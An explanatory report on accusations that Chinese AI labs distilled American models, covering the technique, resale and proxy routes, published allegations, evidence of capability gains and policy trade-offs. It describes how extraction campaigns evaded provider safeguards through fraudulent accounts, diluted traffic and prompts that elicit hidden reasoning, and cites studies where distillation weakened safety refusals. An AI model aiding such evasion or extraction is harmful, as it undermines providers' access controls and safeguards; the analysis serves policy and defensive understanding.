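# Who should be responsible for preventing foreign AI labs from distilling American models: developers, cloud providers or governments

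## What is distillation, and how do foreign labs reach American models?

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Most large AI developers use the technique, usually to make a cheaper version of an expensive model, and nobody objects when they distill their own models.

Since early 2025, American developers, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have accused Chinese AI labs of using false accounts and resold access to collect answers from US models in bulk, then training competing models on those answers. US security agencies have since made the same accusation. China's government calls the accusation groundless. Policymakers in Washington disagree about whether the job of stopping the practice belongs to the developers who sell access to the models, the cloud companies and resellers who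 pass requests along, or the government, which alone can impose sanctions. Some people doubt that much needs to be done to stop it.

US officials use the term "adversarial distillation", and companies use "distillation attacks". A more neutral term is "unauthorized distillation", meaning distillation that breaks the provider's terms of use, typically by using false identities or evading access limits.

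### How a student trains on a teacher's answers

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at calculating with clock times. The developer's software asks a stronger model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The stronger model returns its working (two hours after 9:40 is 11:40, and 35 minutes after 11:40 is 12:15) and its answer, 12:15. The software saves the question, working and answer as one record. After thousands of questions, the developer has a training set.

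A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To train the student, the software feeds it the question and the first part of the teacher's working, up to "35 minutes after 11:40 is", and checks which probabilities the student gives for the next token. Suppose the student gives 0.50 to 11:75, which comes from adding the minutes without carrying the hour, and only 0.20 to the teacher's 12:15. (Real models split these times into several tokens, but this example treats each as one.) The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave the teacher's token, which here is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. The software then adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make 12:15 more likely. Once the student gives 12:15 a probability of 0.80, the penalty is down to about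 0.22.

The same thing happens at every token of every record, so the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the result. That is why labs value reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Training on the steps teaches the student a method it can use on similar questions about trains, while training on the answer "12:15" alone corrects it on only one question.

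An older form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. At the same point in the sentence, the teacher might assign 0.90 to 12:15, 0.08 to 12:05 and 0.02 to 11:75. The student's penalty becomes −Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Each example now carries more information, because the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. A lab can use the whole distribution when it distills its own model, but outsiders rarely can, because commercial services return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. Labs distilling a rival's model therefore generally train on its text, and the present dispute is about this form of distillation.

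Neither method involves taking the teacher's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that make up the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the original model unchanged, but a distiller gets only the model's answers and still needs its own model to train, along with the chips and engineers to do it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank on national security, points out that US companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, and that distillation bypasses these defenses because it uses the answers the companies sell.

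CNAS also describes labs using the teacher to write new practice problems, remove errors from existing training data, and grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning requires grading because the student attempts a hard problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a program still works after translation into another coding language takes a highly capable model. Using the teacher as a grader is harder to detect because a request to score work against a rubric does not resemble copying.

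These procedures work the same way no matter who owns the teacher, and much distillation is open and welcome. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation techniques to build its open model Olmo 3. OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models into custom ones. Google's cloud division has similar offerings, but distilling Google's Gemini models without permission violates the company's terms, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

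Distillation is not itself illegal, but doing it to a proprietary American model often breaks the provider's terms of use. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) called the conduct that US companies had reported "a contractual violation". Lawyers disagree about whether it is also theft or computer fraud.

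### The routes to an American model

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A lab in Beijing that wants Claude's answers therefore has to pose as another customer or buy access from someone who does. Its requests pass through several kinds of business, which control different things.

| Route | What its operator controls | What the model's developer can see |
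|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API (the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers) and its monthly subscriptions | Who may open an account, on what terms, and who gets banned | Nearly everything: prompts, account details, network origin, behavior over time |
| Cloud provider that rents out computing power and also sells access to the model | The customer's account and the records of its use | Little or nothing |
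| Lawful reseller that offers many models through one API | The customer's identity and the choice of where each request goes | The prompts, under the reseller's own credentials |
| Proxy network, which sells access to users the developer has barred | The accounts, the payments and the apparent origin of each request | The prompts, under a false or borrowed name |

A request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, not Anthropic, and Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer. That promise is a selling point for banks and hospitals, but CNAS observes that it may also keep a developer from noticing a distillation campaign against its model.

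Software makers use resellers such as OpenRouter to compare prices and to keep working when one provider has an outage. But a reseller presents its own credentials to the company that runs the model, and it can split one customer's requests among several such companies so that none of them receives them all. The reseller holds the records that would link the requests to the customer but, as CNAS notes, has no obligation to share them. Some users run free routing software themselves, so no third party holds such records.

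The proxy networks, known in China as "transfer stations", are a sizable business. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Tom Uren, 2026) summarizes a study of this gray market by the researcher Zilan Qian. Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forged identity papers, and take payment through Chinese systems. When a developer requires a live identity check, agents recruit people in poor countries to complete it. The customers, most of whom are not AI labs, include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Some of these individuals pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. According to CNAS, one reseller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions through an online storefront, and another operator lists the cost of getting banned as a normal operating expense.

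Some proxy operators can offer this discount partly because they keep their customers' prompts and the model's answers, and sell these logs to Chinese model makers as training data. The student in Shanghai who asked for help with her homework doesn't know that she contributed. A lab that buys such logs doesn't need an account with any American company, so blocking the lab's own accounts would not affect this trade.

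When a lab does run its own campaign, it evades detection largely by diluting its traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks of accounts that spread requests across its API and cloud platforms, replace each banned account with a new one, and mix the lab's traffic with requests from unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The text of the prompts is the one thing a proxy cannot hide, because the model has to receive it to answer. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis still looks harmless, but Anthropic recognizes a campaign when variations of the same request arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

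### The allegations, 2025 to 2026

The dispute began with DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou whose R1 model came out in January 2025 and rivaled some of the best American systems at a very low reported cost. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI and its partner Microsoft soon began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorization. Both companies claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute that favors a hard line on China. At this stage, the public had little evidence beyond the companies' claims.

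On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House select committee on China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes passages in which OpenAI reported that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, using third-party routers to mask where requests came from. OpenAI also reported that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. It traced most distillation to China and some to Russia. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work as it trained R1's successor. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

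Google published its own account the same day, and it gives less support to the story of a Chinese campaign. The company had found a set of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered a wide range of tasks, and Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems caught the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google named no lab or country. It attributed the extraction attempts it had disrupted to researchers and private companies around the world, and said it had seen no direct attacks on its frontier models from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

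Anthropic has published the most specific disclosure of any of the companies. In a post on February 23, it accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and about 150,000, or less than one percent, to DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, whose figures CNAS cites, estimates that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far more than in ordinary chat and more consistent with long coding sessions.

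The three labs targeted different capabilities. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which yields reasoning traces even when the real ones are hidden. It also used Claude as a grader and asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, presumably to teach a model to steer away from such subjects. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis and operating computers, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign when it released a new Claude model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

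Anthropic says it identified who was behind the accounts from internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, request metadata, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the MiniMax campaign against that company's published product plans. Security firms ordinarily base attributions on this sort of evidence, and it is more than OpenAI or Google offered. But outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic's post describes the evidence without reproducing it, apart from one prompt that approximates the real ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these labs, and it argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for controls on chip exports, which it has long supported.

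In April the White House adopted the companies' view. Defense One's *China has 'deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns' to steal US AI models* reports on a memo to federal agencies in which the Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling US systems on an industrial scale, without naming any company. The office conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

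In a letter dated June 10 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Karen Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, gives the letter's figures from a copy that Reuters saw: more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, from The Next Web, reports that the targets were software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. Alibaba did not immediately comment.

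The figures in that letter show why these campaigns are hard to spot. Spread evenly over 45 days and 25,000 accounts, 28.8 million exchanges come to about 26 a day for each account, fewer than a busy programmer makes. The real traffic was surely less even, but a limit on each account strict enough to stop such a campaign would also stop many paying customers.

In July the accusation came from the government. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on July 16 and advertised performance close to the best American systems. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, then wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's newest model, Fable, to build K3, using an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling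 Anthropic's Fable*, and Moonshot had not answered a request for comment when that story ran.

The broadest allegations followed on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among teams of developers, and switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks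 one.

The agencies list the models each company allegedly distilled and the skills it sought. The agencies say Moonshot used GPT-4o data for its K2 model and Fable 5 data for K3, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models for coding and agentic functions. MiniMax allegedly distilled Claude, and also used Anthropic's coding assistant for its own software work and gave it instructions meant to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took.

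These lists are detailed, but they need careful reading. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Three of the twelve, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended and well after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the dates do not fit as written. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI itself published for anyone to download and build on. The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot name models and skills but include no account counts, traffic records or explanation of how the agencies found out. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold such details. The advisory therefore adds official weight to the companies' claims but gives outsiders no new way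 to test them.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 of Chinese institutions' own academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write training examples in foreign languages. They polished and graded the examples before using them to train smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

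According to AsiaOne's version of the investigation, companies then built software to automate the process and hired specialists to prepare the data. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to labs short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once and the team can reuse the answer indefinitely. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, though they do not specifically tell companies to distill American models. An earlier Reuters review, carried in Aaj News' *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, found that distillation was widely used among researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army.

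This is the only evidence in the series that does not come from an accuser. It establishes that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on the output of American ones and said so in print. It is weaker support for the charge of covert extraction on an industrial scale, because a paper built on 10,750 examples involves far less data than the alleged 28.8 million exchanges, and researchers who publish their methods are not hiding them. The case for the false accounts and the volumes still rests on what American companies and agencies report from records they hold.

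### China's reply

Beijing has both denied the accusations and defended distillation as common practice, and the two responses are in some tension. After Kratsios's post about Kimi K3, the Ministry of Commerce said on July 27 that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal backing. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry rejects the charge while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. By September, Beijing was emphasizing the second argument. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry calling distillation a neutral technique and a common practice for "mutual learning among AI models", and promising "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses it as a pretext for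 action against Chinese firms. Alina Maria Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the advisory in those terms. In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) complains that the agencies had provided no evidence.

The ministry argued in July that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to have been copied from them. Fable's release dates give this argument some support. Freifeld reports that US export restrictions imposed on June 12 led Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide, and Uren reports that Anthropic announced its return on June 30, barely two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. A lab could not have built a model of that size from scratch on Fable's answers in the time available. But it could have used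 them in the last stages of training, which are much shorter. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests that a prepared lab can move quickly. The timing is therefore evidence that K3 is not simply a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable to improve it.

The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard. In the same July statement, which CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) also reported, it said that "many" American companies have distilled Chinese models, but it named none. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the leading Chinese models are largely open-weight. DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation, so an American startup that distills it breaks no terms and doesn't need a false name. American companies, by contrast, object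 to the use of access that they had refused to sell.

In private, Chinese officials have been less categorical. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. According to a US official familiar with the exchange, it also said it was open to acting against conduct that did amount to theft, but made no concrete commitment.

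## How much does distillation help Chinese labs, and who bears the loss?

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, according to AsiaOne, and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Outsiders can't settle the question directly because the accused companies don't disclose all their training data, and each American company sees only the requests that reach its own models. The available evidence comes from experiments on small models, estimates by researchers who train models, and release dates.

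### What a student gains from a stronger teacher

The simplest test of distillation is to train a weak model on a strong one's output and compare its scores before and after. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports such a test, with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, as the student and GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the teachers. The student initially scored 0.76 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on questions and final answers alone raised its score to 3.43 percent, while training on the teachers' reasoning traces raised it to between 52 and 55 percent.

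The gain was much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Training on the traces raised the student's score from 1 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, but training on bare answers raised it to 11 percent, so the traces added at most about five points. Even the large gain on GSM8K may overstate what the student learned, because part of it could come from the habit of writing out its working before answering.

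Larger student models retain more of their teacher model's abilities. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes results for four of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its own R1 model. AIME and MATH consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
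|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

These scores combine what the student models gained from R1 with what Qwen could already do. Epoch AI tries to isolate the gain from distillation by estimating how much more pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. It estimates several times more for GPQA and orders of magnitude more for MATH. Epoch AI finds that gap suspicious because it suggests that a narrow test can overstate the benefit of distillation. For broad ability, it guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a lab needs by several times, though probably less than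 tenfold.

That would still be a substantial saving. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. If distillation cut a lab's computing needs by a factor of four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

Labs train reasoning models partly by imitation and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same math questions. In almost every case, models trained by reinforcement learning alone scored higher than models that only imitated a teacher model. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, but the team had the resources to test that combination only on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Its main teacher was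 a mid-sized Qwen model, far from the frontier.

When the researchers allowed many attempts at each problem, the distilled models solved more problems than the models trained with reinforcement learning, even though they were right less often on the first try. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already reaches sometimes. Distillation adds to the solutions a model can reach, and reinforcement learning then makes it reach them reliably. Distilling a better model can therefore help even a lab that is good at reinforcement learning, but it won't get a lab to the frontier without that skill.

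### What Chinese labs probably gained

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute, assessed Anthropic's February disclosure soon after it appeared, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimates that the labs collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax, compared with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data behind Olmo 3. He writes that a data set ten times the size of Olmo 3's would be quite reasonable, so the collected data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one. But he also points out that some teacher models' outputs unexpectedly make a student model worse, and that a lab has to do its own reinforcement learning whatever data it has collected. He concludes that distillation is not "a crucial factor" in what these labs' post-training can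 achieve.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges may matter slightly more than Lambert suggests when he calls them negligible. He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens in total, and Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. But DeepSeek used some of the exchanges for grading and for politically safe replies, and making a small model more like R1 is easier than improving a model already near the frontier.

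In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that the effect of distillation is shrinking. Labs use a teacher's answers mainly to seed a new skill, and they gain most in fields where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. A long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning follows, and it accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3, but the US agencies say Moonshot used "significant" Fable data to train it.

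*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) is more dismissive. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distills from other models. He notes that DeepSeek's original R1 paper describes a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no borrowed reasoning traces. That version was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. This is good evidence that a lab can develop reasoning without copying it. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek got no benefit from American models, because the experiment started from V3, which the agencies allege was also trained on distilled data.

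People who think distillation matters a great deal often point to the shrinking American lead. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, calls distillation a major driver of that trend and cites a popular leaderboard on which the gap fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. SCSP, a Washington think tank that favors stronger protection for American models, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* in October 2026. The paper tracks the lead on an index of more than 50 benchmarks, where it fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

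SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese engineers with genuine advances. Its figures also don't fit the official account well. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", shortly before the gap was narrowest, and the American lead then roughly tripled during a year of alleged heavy distillation. The chart therefore doesn't support a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out either, because earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed and the gap also depends on how fast American labs improve.

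In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are good evidence that the labs wanted the data, but much weaker evidence of how much it improved their models.

The advisory's dates are a further problem in DeepSeek's case. Three of the twelve American models it lists are too recent for the agencies' own timetable, and most of the others came out too late to have helped train the original V3 and R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" existed by then. Claude 3.7 followed in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 previews in the spring, and Grok 4 in July. The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 rivaled. The later models may have contributed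 to DeepSeek's updates, but they couldn't have helped train the original R1, which first caused the alarm.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, points out that DeepSeek's models are among the most powerful in China, yet Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. If distillation were the core of Chinese development, one might expect the heaviest distillers to have the best models. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Anthropic counted only the traffic to Claude that it detected and could trace, and OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of harvesting its models. American companies are not always sure whether their models have been distilled. In July, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether the makers of recent Chinese models had distilled GPT systems (Axios,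 *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

On this evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese labs a good deal of time and computing power without being the foundation of their work. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, expects a complete cutoff to set labs back temporarily, with independent labs hurt more than technology giants that have their own data. Beren thinks Chinese labs could replace the American models' answers by paying Chinese experts to write solutions, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and easier.

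### Do safeguards carry over to the student?

American officials worry that distillation spreads a model's skills without its safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios wrote in the White House's April memo that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. In several experiments, however, the student model never acquired its teacher's safeguards, although "strip" suggests that it starts with them.

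*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a Llama model on answers from Meditron, a medical model, and tested both on 50 harmful medical prompts. The Llama model answered 23 of the prompts unsafely before the training and 43 afterward, compared with 33 for Meditron. Fifty handwritten prompts are a small test, however, and Meditron, which failed on most of them, had few safeguards to pass on.

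*DART* (2026) reports a similar result from teaching a student model to reason about when demographic differences justify different treatment. The student learned the reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. After further training to fix this, the final model was more accurate and less toxic than the baseline, so a lab that wants safeguards can put them back.

Harmless training data can also weaken a student's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes most of this weakening to the template used to format the student's training text, and less to the teacher's answers. Distillation doesn't weaken every protection. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models gave away private information in 50 percent of trials on one attack, compared with 97 percent for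 ordinary instruction-trained models. But they produced stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts (10.5 percent compared with 4.9 percent).

A distiller therefore can't count on inheriting an American model's safeguards, and a lab that wants them has to do its own safety training. Chinese models often seem to need more of it. In an assessment of seven Chinese developers, CNAS (2026) reports that agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But that figure compares finished products, so it can't separate the effect of distillation from that of DeepSeek's own priorities.

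### What American developers lose

US officials privately estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year, but they have published no calculation to support the figure.

Unpaid use of the models can't account for the loss. Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens for the output of Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in February 2026. At that price, even 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's range, would have cost only $10 million. The larger campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would add about $18 million if its exchanges were equally long. The people behind the accounts presumably paid for some of this use.

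Most of any loss in the billions must therefore come from customers who choose a cheap Chinese model over an American one. To estimate that loss, the officials would need to know how many of those customers would otherwise have paid American prices, and how many would have rejected the Chinese model if its maker had never distilled. The available data doesn't include either number. Chen and Li cite data from the reseller OpenRouter, where Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September. Epoch AI cautions that such rankings are misleading because most Claude customers don't go through OpenRouter. Chinese labs would also attract some business on price alone. American labs have probably lost some revenue, but putting the loss in the billions is a guess.

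### What the public loses and gains

The best-documented public harm is military use. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), the earlier Reuters review of Chinese military research covered more than 80 papers and patents, and the American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds similar work on surveillance, public security and cyber operations. The published experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024. Jamestown treats these experiments as the minimum extent of such work, because Chinese institutions have good reasons to keep newer work secret.

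Armed forces also use commercial Chinese models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* cites research on Russian developers who adapt Qwen and DeepSeek models for the battlefield in Ukraine. This is solid evidence that armed forces use models from companies accused of distillation, but nobody has measured whether distillation made those models more useful to them.

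The argument about the American lead has the same gap. Wildeford and Bearman fear that the harm compounds, since a lab that distills a better coding model can use it to speed up its next round of research, but they concede that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed". A reader commented under their essay that they present distillation as an existential threat to the industry and then admit in one sentence that its true effect is largely unknown. A subtler risk they raise is that distillation could make China's labs look more self-sufficient than they are. The United States might then plan badly, as it did when it overestimated Soviet missile production during the Cold War.

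The public gains are easier to see. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. American labs learn from these models too. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reports in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling. This was legal, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict the equivalent use of Claude or GPT. Some skills may therefore have passed from an American model to a Chinese one through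 false accounts, and then to an American startup under an open license.

The share of this benefit that comes from distillation is as uncertain as the share of the harm, and the two rise together. If distillation contributes little to Chinese models, it adds little to their military value or their usefulness to startups. If it is the core of Chinese AI development, as the agencies maintain, it is also a large part of the reason anyone can download a near-frontier model for free. The White House, which stresses the harm, and defenders of open models, who stress the benefit, would both have trouble claiming that one is large while ignoring the other.

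### Why it matters who bears the loss

A developer has its own reasons to prevent a loss it would bear. Suppose that better checks on customers would cost $50 million a year and save the developer $30 million in sales. A company that cares only about profit will not adopt them, even if they would also spare the public $100 million in harm from military use and weak safeguards. That would be a reason for the government to require the checks or help pay for them.

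Private incentives can also lead a developer to do too much to prevent distillation. If the same checks saved the developer $60 million in sales, it would adopt them even if the resulting scarcity of good open models cost startups and researchers more than that. A Chinese lab that is blocked by one developer may also switch to a competitor's model, so the block would protect that developer's business without benefiting the public.

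The figures are invented, but they show why a total of "billions a year" wouldn't settle who should act. If the loss is mainly lost sales, developers have the motive and the contracts to deal with it. Military use is different, because most of the harm falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Sokhansanj makes a similar distinction. He thinks public interests justify securing access to frontier models, sharing information about threats and punishing unlawful conduct, but not rules that mainly shield AI companies from competition.

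### The case for doing little

The most modest position is that distillation needs no special prevention, because its effect is limited, Chinese labs could replace the data, and the whole industry does it. The last claim has the most direct evidence. In Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, a lawyer asked him whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk answered that AI companies generally distill one another and, when pressed, said "Partly". In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. He adds that American developers have rarely enforced their terms against anyone except, recently, Chinese companies.

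Critics, including China's government, also accuse American developers of hypocrisy. These companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without permission, and now object when others train on their models' outputs. Beren also compares distillation to American labs paying experts to write out solutions, which he calls distilling from humans. That comparison is weak because the experts agree to the work and are paid. Scraping is a closer parallel because many of the writers never agreed to it.

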